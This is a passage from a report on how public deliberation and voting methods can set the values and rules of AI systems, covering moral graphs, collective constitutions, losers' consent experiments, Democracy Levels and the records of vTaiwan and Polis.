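2. The chatbot turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to. One participant's card might be about helping the girl find people with more life experience.
3. The participant reads three stories, written by GPT-4, about people who move from one value to another, and decides whether each person became wiser.
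4. If most participants who judge a move agree that it was a gain in wisdom, the software draws an arrow from the old value to the new one.
5. PageRank, a method that Google developed for ranking web pages, finds the values at the top. A value ranks highly if people consider it wiser than other highly ranked values.

If people think B is wiser than A, and C is wiser than B, both judgements count towards C even if nobody compared it with A. In the abortion example, "informed autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had considered having an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank list but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The method may therefore give weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts, though this evidence covers only one value on one topic.

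The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants where their own value was on it, and 89% considered its position fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, so the process does a little of what deliberation does.

The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may be due to persuasive writing. Researchers could test this by showing other participants a story in which the change is reversed.

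| Method | What the public provides | Who or what applies it | Main result | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Alignment | Outcomes and values | Experts write rules and a model grades responses | Scores match expert ratings | Effects on users |
| Collective Constitutional AI | General principles | The model interprets them in training | Less social bias | Whether the model follows each principle |
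| Moral graph | Values for each situation | A model looks up the wisest value | 89% find their value's position fair | Training a model on the graph |

### What the laboratories have done since

For *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each of several sensitive prompts and explain their choices. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

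OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants judged particular responses, and the company inferred general principles from their answers. This avoids asking people about abstract statements, but it brings back the problem with Alice's choice, because a ranking combines aims with predictions. OpenAI also had to consider risks that participants could not see in a single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

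Anthropic did not repeat the public exercise when it rewrote Claude's constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the new version published on 21 January 2026, lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors and includes several Claude models and many other people among its contributors. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. Landemore objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in the rewrite.

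Anthropic rewrote Claude's constitution because Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand the reasons for their instructions so that they can apply broad principles with judgement. If this is right, a list of short statements that passed a vote is a poor format for a public constitution. A public process would also have to collect people's reasons, which Polis does not do.

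### Extending public values to new cases

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to use standing principles for regulation as well as for chatbots. They expect AI systems to act too quickly for human regulators. In one of their examples, a powerful company's AI secures permits for a project that displaces many people before they can respond.

They propose that AI representatives negotiate on the public's behalf. Each would speak for a whole population, using a structured record of its values, such as a moral graph. Without polling anyone, it would work out what those values imply for the new project and argue for limits on it. It would also have to give reasons that people could trace back to the values they had endorsed.

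Edelman and colleagues prefer this to predicting which policies people would approve, because predictions based on past preferences don't come with reasons and may miss changes of mind. The tracing is an advantage because residents could point to the step where the representative went wrong. But nobody has built such a representative, and the paper leaves open how it could stay democratically legitimate while working too fast for people to supervise. The evidence on language models that predict considered judgements is also discouraging.

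Landemore proposed a more gradual approach in August 2026. She would start with quick principles and replace them as slower deliberations finish:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to consult people around the world. Within months, this produces a short draft on what people want AI to do and never do, with separate results for each region.
2. People deliberate with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of the draft.
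3. Citizens' assemblies meet in as many countries as possible, ideally alongside referendums. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

If AI develops faster than expected, there is at least a draft to work from. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels cites Engaged California, a state platform where people are deliberating about AI and work, as an example of the second stage in practice.

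Anthropic's research has not yet shown that the first stage can work, although Landemore thinks it has. The public constitution came from about 1,000 people in one country, while the 81,000 interviews covered 159 countries but did not ask anyone to agree on principles. A chatbot consultation would also mostly reach people who already use AI. Its draft could still be useful if the later stages take place, but without them a hurried summary of raw opinion could remain in force for years.

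### Who interprets the principles?

A principle can win nearly everyone's support because people interpret it differently. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model instructed to be helpful could provide the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. Voters who approved of "helpfulness" have not chosen among these responses, so the choice is left to the model and the company that trained it.

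OpenAI found the same problem when models ranked responses by its Model Spec. The rankings could change depending on which model did the ranking, so replacing the model could change the policy without a vote.

More specific principles would leave less room for interpretation. *C3AI* cites research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make a model relatively harmless, but specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. Yet specific rules are more likely to miss new situations, which was Anthropic's complaint. Chain of Alignment offers a compromise in which the public sets broad objectives and experts write specific rules. This gives the experts a lot of power, but at least anyone can read their rules and challenge them.

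Organisers could also record examples alongside each principle. Participants would approve "be helpful", then decide what it means in the exam case and a dozen others. Huang and colleagues suggest something similar. Organisers could withhold some of the participants' decisions from the model and check whether it reaches the same ones.

The public's examples will never cover everything. Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether values carry over between scenarios by showing participants cards from their own scenario and from the other two. Participants chose each kind as wise about 38% of the time. But the software had picked cards that resembled the participant's own value, which probably made values look more transferable than they are. Some situations also have no human precedent. No person has ever talked with hundreds of millions of people at once, so a value that works well for one adviser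 may do harm when a chatbot applies it everywhere.

### When to ask the public again

Principles also go out of date, either because the facts change or because people change their minds. Separating aims from predictions helps when the facts change. If AI agents become much more reliable, experts can relax the rule about asking before every payment without another public vote, because the aim is still to prevent mistakes. Changes of mind are harder to deal with. Views on policy faded within ten months of the Dallas deliberation. Broad aims may last longer, but the experiments described here did not follow up with their participants to check.

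A system therefore needs triggers that send a question back to people. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, suggest three signs that a model should not simply answer: its objectives conflict, the people affected disagree about values, or it lacks important information. Missing information is usually a matter for the user, who can supply it. The other two may need a public decision if they keep coming up. Together with the problems above, they suggest the following triggers:

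| Trigger | How to detect it | Who should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Two principles often conflict | Responses that follow one tend to break the other | The public sets priorities |
| A principle is ambiguous | Different models apply it differently | The public decides example cases |
| A new kind of case appears | No existing rule or example covers it | The public, after a briefing |
| A rule doesn't achieve its aim | Data on what happened to users | Experts revise the rule |
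| People change their minds | Regular votes by a new sample | The public reconsiders the aim |

AI systems can't yet be trusted to detect these problems themselves. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 difficult prompts, and the models identified the difficulty and handled it properly in only 13.7% of the 364 responses. Including partial successes raised the figure to 27.2%. The prompts were artificial, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. But a model that doesn't detect a conflict won't refer the case to anyone, so outside reviewers would have to check a random sample of its decisions as well as the ones it flags.

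Even a good detector could overwhelm the public with questions. If an AI system handled a billion requests a day and referred one in a million, the public would receive 1,000 questions a day, far more than people have time to consider properly. Organisers would have to group similar cases and put a few general questions to the public at regular intervals. In the meantime, the system could use a cautious default, such as asking the user before it acts.

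Checking whether people have changed their minds is much cheaper. Each of Chain of Alignment's final votes took about 300 people. If support for an objective fell from 96% to 90%, a repeat vote with a new sample of that size would usually detect the drop. Most governments and any large AI company could afford to hold a vote every year, and a significant fall could trigger a full deliberation. Organisers should also set an expiry date for each principle, because people may keep approving familiar wording long after its practical effects have changed.

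## What gives the result authority, and has anyone acted on it?

A standing principle guides an AI system only if whoever controls the system decides to apply it, and the same is true of a bridging statement or a mini-public's verdict. An elected government can point to the votes that put it in office, but someone who wants a company or a ministry to follow an algorithm's output needs a different argument. Researchers disagree about whether a good one exists.

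### Is there a collective will to find?

Revel and Pénigaud think algorithms can represent a collective will but can't discover one. They argue this partly from voting theory, where defensible rules can pick different winners from the same opinions, as with the Meta forum's question about chatbot reminders.

Revel and Pénigaud also argue that people's preferences depend on how someone asks for them. A person may vote one way in public, where they must answer for their choice, and another way in secret, where they are protected from pressure, and neither vote is obviously the real preference. They conclude that any statement of the collective will is at best a "reasonable representation". Such a representation responds to real changes in opinion, but it can be wrong, and a different one may be just as reasonable.

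They insist on this for a political reason. If a government could claim to know exactly what the people want, its opponents would appear to be resisting their own will, and the government could use that as an excuse to silence them.

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya and colleagues hold that a public will can be sensed and should steer the most powerful systems, from governments to superhuman AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

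1. Humanity should keep the ability to choose its own future.
2. Powerful systems push the world towards some futures and away from others, so whoever sets their aims is in effect choosing the future.
3. The aims should therefore come from what people want, because any other source risks taking that choice away from them.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Konya and colleagues define the will of humanity as the collection of all individual wills, including those that contradict each other. Such a collection can exist even if there is no single collective answer. With the chatbot reminders, each person's preferences may be definite, and the difficulty begins only when someone has to choose one policy for everybody. Konya and colleagues accept that this step needs an aggregation rule, but they don't say which one is right. This is a large gap in a proposal for steering AI, because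 a system has to act, and different rules would make it act differently.

The point about how people are asked is harder for Konya and colleagues to accommodate, because it applies to individuals as well as groups. Someone might oppose payments by AI agents at a public meeting but support them in a private questionnaire, and both answers could meet the conditions Konya and colleagues set for evidence of a person's will.

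Still, the lack of a single collective will doesn't by itself show that an algorithm's output should never be binding. Election results also depend on the voting rule, and they bind everyone. Revel and Pénigaud accept this and defend voting on other grounds. Everyone can see how votes become a result, and voters decide for themselves how their preferences count. Citizens can hold officials responsible for decisions, but they can't hold a language model responsible. And if people defer to a machine because it supposedly knows better, nobody is in a position to object.

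These are good reasons not to let a language model decide. They apply much less to a count of private answers given after a deliberative poll, because anyone with the data could repeat the count. The problem with that count is that most of the public had no vote.

### Should language models stay out of formal decisions?

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) starts from six benefits of democracy: it treats people as equals, gives them control over those who hold power, lets them take part in public life, reconciles competing interests, allows people to change their minds through contact with others, and leads to better decisions.

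A language model could help with several of these, for instance by summarising thousands of responses to a consultation. Lazar and Manuali worry most about using one to reconcile competing interests. Someone who loses a majority vote can at least see why, but if a model writes and selects a consensus statement, the losing side can't inspect how it did so, and another run might have produced a different statement. When a lot is at stake, people also have a reason to manipulate the model with hidden instructions.

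They would therefore keep language models out of formal decisions and use them in informal public debate. Models could moderate online discussions, rank social media posts by something better than engagement, or explain government information in plain language. They could also support forums where people explore one another's views, as long as nobody treats the output as settling a dispute.

One reply is to have a model write the drafts and let people choose among them. In the Habermas Machine, participants rank the final drafts, and anyone could check the count. But the model selects which four of its 64 drafts they see, so the objection shifts to the model's control of the agenda.

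Lazar and Manuali also doubt that democracies are short of policy proposals. A dispute in Taiwan about selling alcohol online tests this view. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), the finance ministry, merchants and groups worried about children buying alcohol had been talking for about four years without progress. In March 2016, around 450 people began proposing and voting on solutions through vTaiwan. Within weeks they had recommendations, and by late April the government had put them into a draft bill. A new government then took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law. A new way of finding proposals broke the deadlock, but Lazar and Manuali are right that a good compromise can still fail for ordinary political reasons.

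Lazar and Manuali's division between formal and informal is harder to apply to AI companies. When a company sets rules for its chatbot, there is usually no public vote to protect from interference. If the public's statement stays informal, the company decides. Lazar and Manuali see little harm in using language models to consult people about chatbots, because they think equality and control matter much more when the state is using force. But AI agents that handle people's money or medical care have more serious effects than a chatbot's manner of speaking, so it matters more who controls their rules.

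### Winning over the losers

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept an outcome as legitimate even though they wanted a different one. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could increase it. They recruited 181 people in the United States, balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives, to vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for hiring domestically.

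The researchers varied whether participants had an interview and whether they saw a map, which made four groups of 42 to 48 people. The interview came first and was a 45-minute spoken conversation with an AI about the participant's life and opinions. The map placed other people by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants who saw it had to open three profiles, one each from the people with low, medium and high predicted support, where they could read and hear excerpts from those people's interviews. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

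| Measure | Effect of the map alone | Effect of the interview alone |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | +0.77 | Not significant |
| Trust in the process | +0.71 | Not significant |
| Willingness to comply | +0.34 (borderline) | Not significant |
| Feeling heard | +0.29 (borderline) | +0.51 |

(Effects are in standard deviations, compared with people who had neither.)

The map didn't measurably change people's opinions of the policies. People seem to have trusted the process more while still disagreeing with the result, which is what losers' consent requires.

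The map increased trust much less among people who had given an interview, by an estimated 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, any system that asks a lot of its participants has a problem, because the people who put in the most effort may find it hardest to accept a loss.

The comparison also favored the map, because people without it saw little more than the result. A short written explanation might have helped them nearly as much. The hiring rule was imaginary, so nothing real depended on the outcome, and saying that one would comply with such a rule is easier than complying with a real one.

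A more worrying reading of the experiment is that hearing real people's reasons increased trust in a vote that had not taken place. The researchers had fixed the results in advance and chosen which profiles to show so that the crowd appeared to support the decision, which was a sensible way to make sure that everybody lost. One participant rightly suspected that the percentages were not real, but felt reassured on hearing their own voice among the profiles, which were genuine. An organisation could use the same display to win consent it did not deserve, so losers also need someone independent to check the count.

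### Appeals and control of the agenda

Participants in follow-up interviews wanted more than other people's stories. One said that majority support was not a reason in itself, because it did not show whether the policy would be good for business. Others wanted to amend the proposals or vote again after hearing the arguments.

Taiwan's government offers a modest version of a right to reasons on Join, its own petition platform. MIT Technology Review reports that if a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures, any agency that has agreed to take part must explain point by point why it accepts or rejects the request. The agency can still refuse, but people can then dispute its specific reasons.

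Control over the agenda is harder to share. Revel and Pénigaud think citizens' assemblies are weak on this point because their sponsors choose the experts and frame the question. Polis should do better because participants can write their own statements, but organisers still have more control than this suggests. In the 119 conversations that Gelauff studied, organisers wrote a median of 23 statements before voting began. In the conversations he could classify, they rejected about 45% of the roughly 37,000 statements that participants submitted. A few large conversations account for much of that figure, and many of the rejected statements may have been duplicates or abuse. But Polis doesn't tell participants whether a moderator has accepted their statement, so they don't know if there is a rejection to appeal.

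When organisers reject a statement after people have voted on it, Polis also excludes those votes when it forms the groups. Gelauff counted 180,944 such votes, and 89% of them were real votes rather than the automatic "agree" that Polis records for a statement's author. Organisers could reduce suspicion by publishing the moderation rules beforehand and giving a reason for each rejection.

### From advice to binding power

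A company can announce that "the public helped to write our rules" whether it followed the public's advice or ignored most of it. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale that makes the difference clear. Their Democracy Levels measure how much power an organisation has handed over. The right-hand column applies them to a company that sets rules for payments by AI agents:

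| Level | Role of the public process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A mini-public suggests a spending limit, and the company decides what to do with it |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect by default | The limit applies unless the company vetoes it under a procedure set beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must apply the limit if this is legal and technically possible |
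| 4 | Starts automatically under agreed conditions | A new mini-public meets before each major model is released |
| 5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies, which check one another, decide when and how mini-publics meet |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums at Level 1. Anthropic's public constitution arguably reached Level 1 too, and the company later used one of the constitution's principles for a model it released. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, is at Level 4 for those cases but only at Level 1 for its advice on wider policy. The Board wasn't designed to represent the public, which shows that a process can reach a high level without being democratic.

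Binding a company to the participants' decision makes things worse if they are badly informed or easy to manipulate, so a higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues therefore separately assess the quality of the process, the public's trust and the organisation's ability to keep its promise. They think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision has large effects on people who can't easily avoid them.

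Revel and Konya are both co-authors, although their other papers differ. Their co-authorship is compatible with those differences because Ovadya and colleagues mainly consider processes in which people deliberate and decide, perhaps with help from AI. Someone can support giving binding power to a mini-public and still oppose giving it to a language model's summary.

A binding decision can also be temporary. Ovadya and colleagues mention one that lasts two years, or until a model passes a particular test.

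For most AI companies, Level 2 looks like a realistic next step. The company could still veto a dangerous or illegal rule, but it would have to do so openly, whereas at Level 1 it can drop a recommendation without anyone noticing.

### What governments and companies did with the results

vTaiwan has the longest record. In its best-known case, the 2015 consultation on Uber, seven statements won almost universal approval. Audrey Tang, who later became digital minister, took them into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. The transport ministry then revised several clauses of the relevant rules, as Moats and Tseng report in *Sorting a Public?*

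The table sets this beside four other consultations, including a pilot that Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, ran with a grant from OpenAI:

| Consultation | Who took part | Method | What they recommended | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | 1,737 volunteers | Polis | Fair regulation, registered vehicles, freedom for drivers to join several fleets | The ministry changed the rules |
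| vTaiwan on alcohol, 2016 | About 450 volunteers | Online proposals and votes | Sales through a few platforms, by credit card, with collection at convenience stores | A draft bill, withdrawn after a change of government |
| Join on caning criminals, 2018 | More than 10,000 voters | Polis | Prevention, in place of a yes or no to caning | Alcohol locks and the seizure of drunk drivers' cars were under consideration that August |
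| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Polis, ranked by group-informed consensus | Principles for a chatbot | A research model, and one principle in a released model |
| Recursive Public, 2023 | 1,067 people, mostly volunteers | Polis, with summaries by people and language models | Transparency, wide consultation, attention to environmental costs | The team sent the results to OpenAI, which had not committed to act on them |

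By August 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 cases, and its website claimed that 80% had led to "decisive government action", a high rate for a process with no legal force. The figure is vTaiwan's own, and the government chose to use the platform only for digital economy issues. Officials may have picked questions on which they were already willing to act. Critics wanted them to try it on pension and labour reform, where more people had something to lose.

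Taiwan's officials did not have to follow the results of vTaiwan consultations. The Computational Democracy Project reports that staff from the agencies responsible for an issue must take part and that they receive special training for it. Jason Hsu, a legislator who helped set up vTaiwan, still called it "a tiger without teeth". This would be Level 1 on the Democracy Levels scale, though the officials were unusually attentive.

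The fate of the alcohol bill suggests that a promise from the current government is not enough. A law could require any later government to vote on the recommendations or publish its reasons for dropping them. In 2018, legislators were due to consider a bill that would require the government to "support" open deliberation on digital issues, but it was unclear how much influence the results would have.

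Recursive Public faced a different obstacle, as agreement varied widely between its consultations. Chatham House (a think tank), vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute (a research organisation) first asked people about their priorities for governing AI. At least 70% of voters agreed with 307 of the 389 statements. The team then asked whether AI should adapt its answers on subjects such as women's rights to local laws and cultures. Only 2 of 51 statements reached the same level of agreement among young people from several countries, compared with 43 of 75 in Taiwan.

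People agree easily on broad priorities, but a company that consults them only on those can follow their advice and still decide the narrower questions as it likes. Devine and colleagues recommend following each broad consultation with narrower ones, connected to decisions that participants care about. No decision-maker was waiting for the results of their own pilot. Its participants were also a poor match for the public, since about half of the main international group worked in or around AI and roughly 65% were men.

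Low turnout can also weaken a consultation's authority. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes vTaiwan's December 2024 deliberation on AI regulation, in which 104 people voted online and 44 came to a workshop in Taipei. A group this small can find useful arguments, but a legislature would have little reason to treat its votes as the will of Taiwan's 23 million people.

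### Who owns the platform, and who checks it?

Whoever runs a consultation can influence the result without changing any votes, by choosing the question, the software or the moderators. Companies that consult the public about AI usually commission the process, receive the results first and decide what to publish. Critics call the worst cases "democracy-washing". Some researchers also have ties to the platforms and companies involved. Konya works at Remesh, and Revel joined Meta after starting the paper with Pénigaud. These ties are a reason to want outside checks, though they don't make the researchers' arguments wrong.

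It can be unclear who is responsible for even a famous public platform. The Computational Democracy Project describes vTaiwan as run by Taiwan's Public Digital Innovation Service, a government body. MIT Technology Review and Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* say that g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, runs it. A participant with a complaint would need to know which one to contact.

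Open code helps people check results, but it doesn't replace an audit. Because Polis publishes its code, Gelauff could confirm the bug that switched off its weighting of statements, but the bug still lasted 16 months. He also couldn't reproduce the groups that Polis had reported, because they depend on earlier calculations that the published data leave out. An outsider can therefore recount the votes on a statement but can't fully check the claim that "two camps" agreed on it.

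An auditor should read the statements as well as rerun the calculations. Moats and Tseng followed the Uber consultation day by day and found more varied positions, and more room for dialogue, than a split between supporters and opponents suggests. On the published map, the participants look more like one long spectrum than two separate clusters.

Gelauff recommends that platforms record their settings and what each participant saw throughout a consultation. If a language model drafts or summarises text, organisers should also save the exact model, its instructions and the drafts it rejected. Rerunning the model may produce different text, so an auditor needs the original record to see which drafts the public could not vote on.

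Ovadya and colleagues suggest that an outside organisation run the process, much as specialist firms supply election systems, and that independent watchdogs monitor the process and what happens to its results. The company would still pay for the work, so a contractor that wants to be hired again would have a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Funding from several companies or from a public body would reduce that pressure. The watchdogs should also be free to publish their findings without the company's approval.
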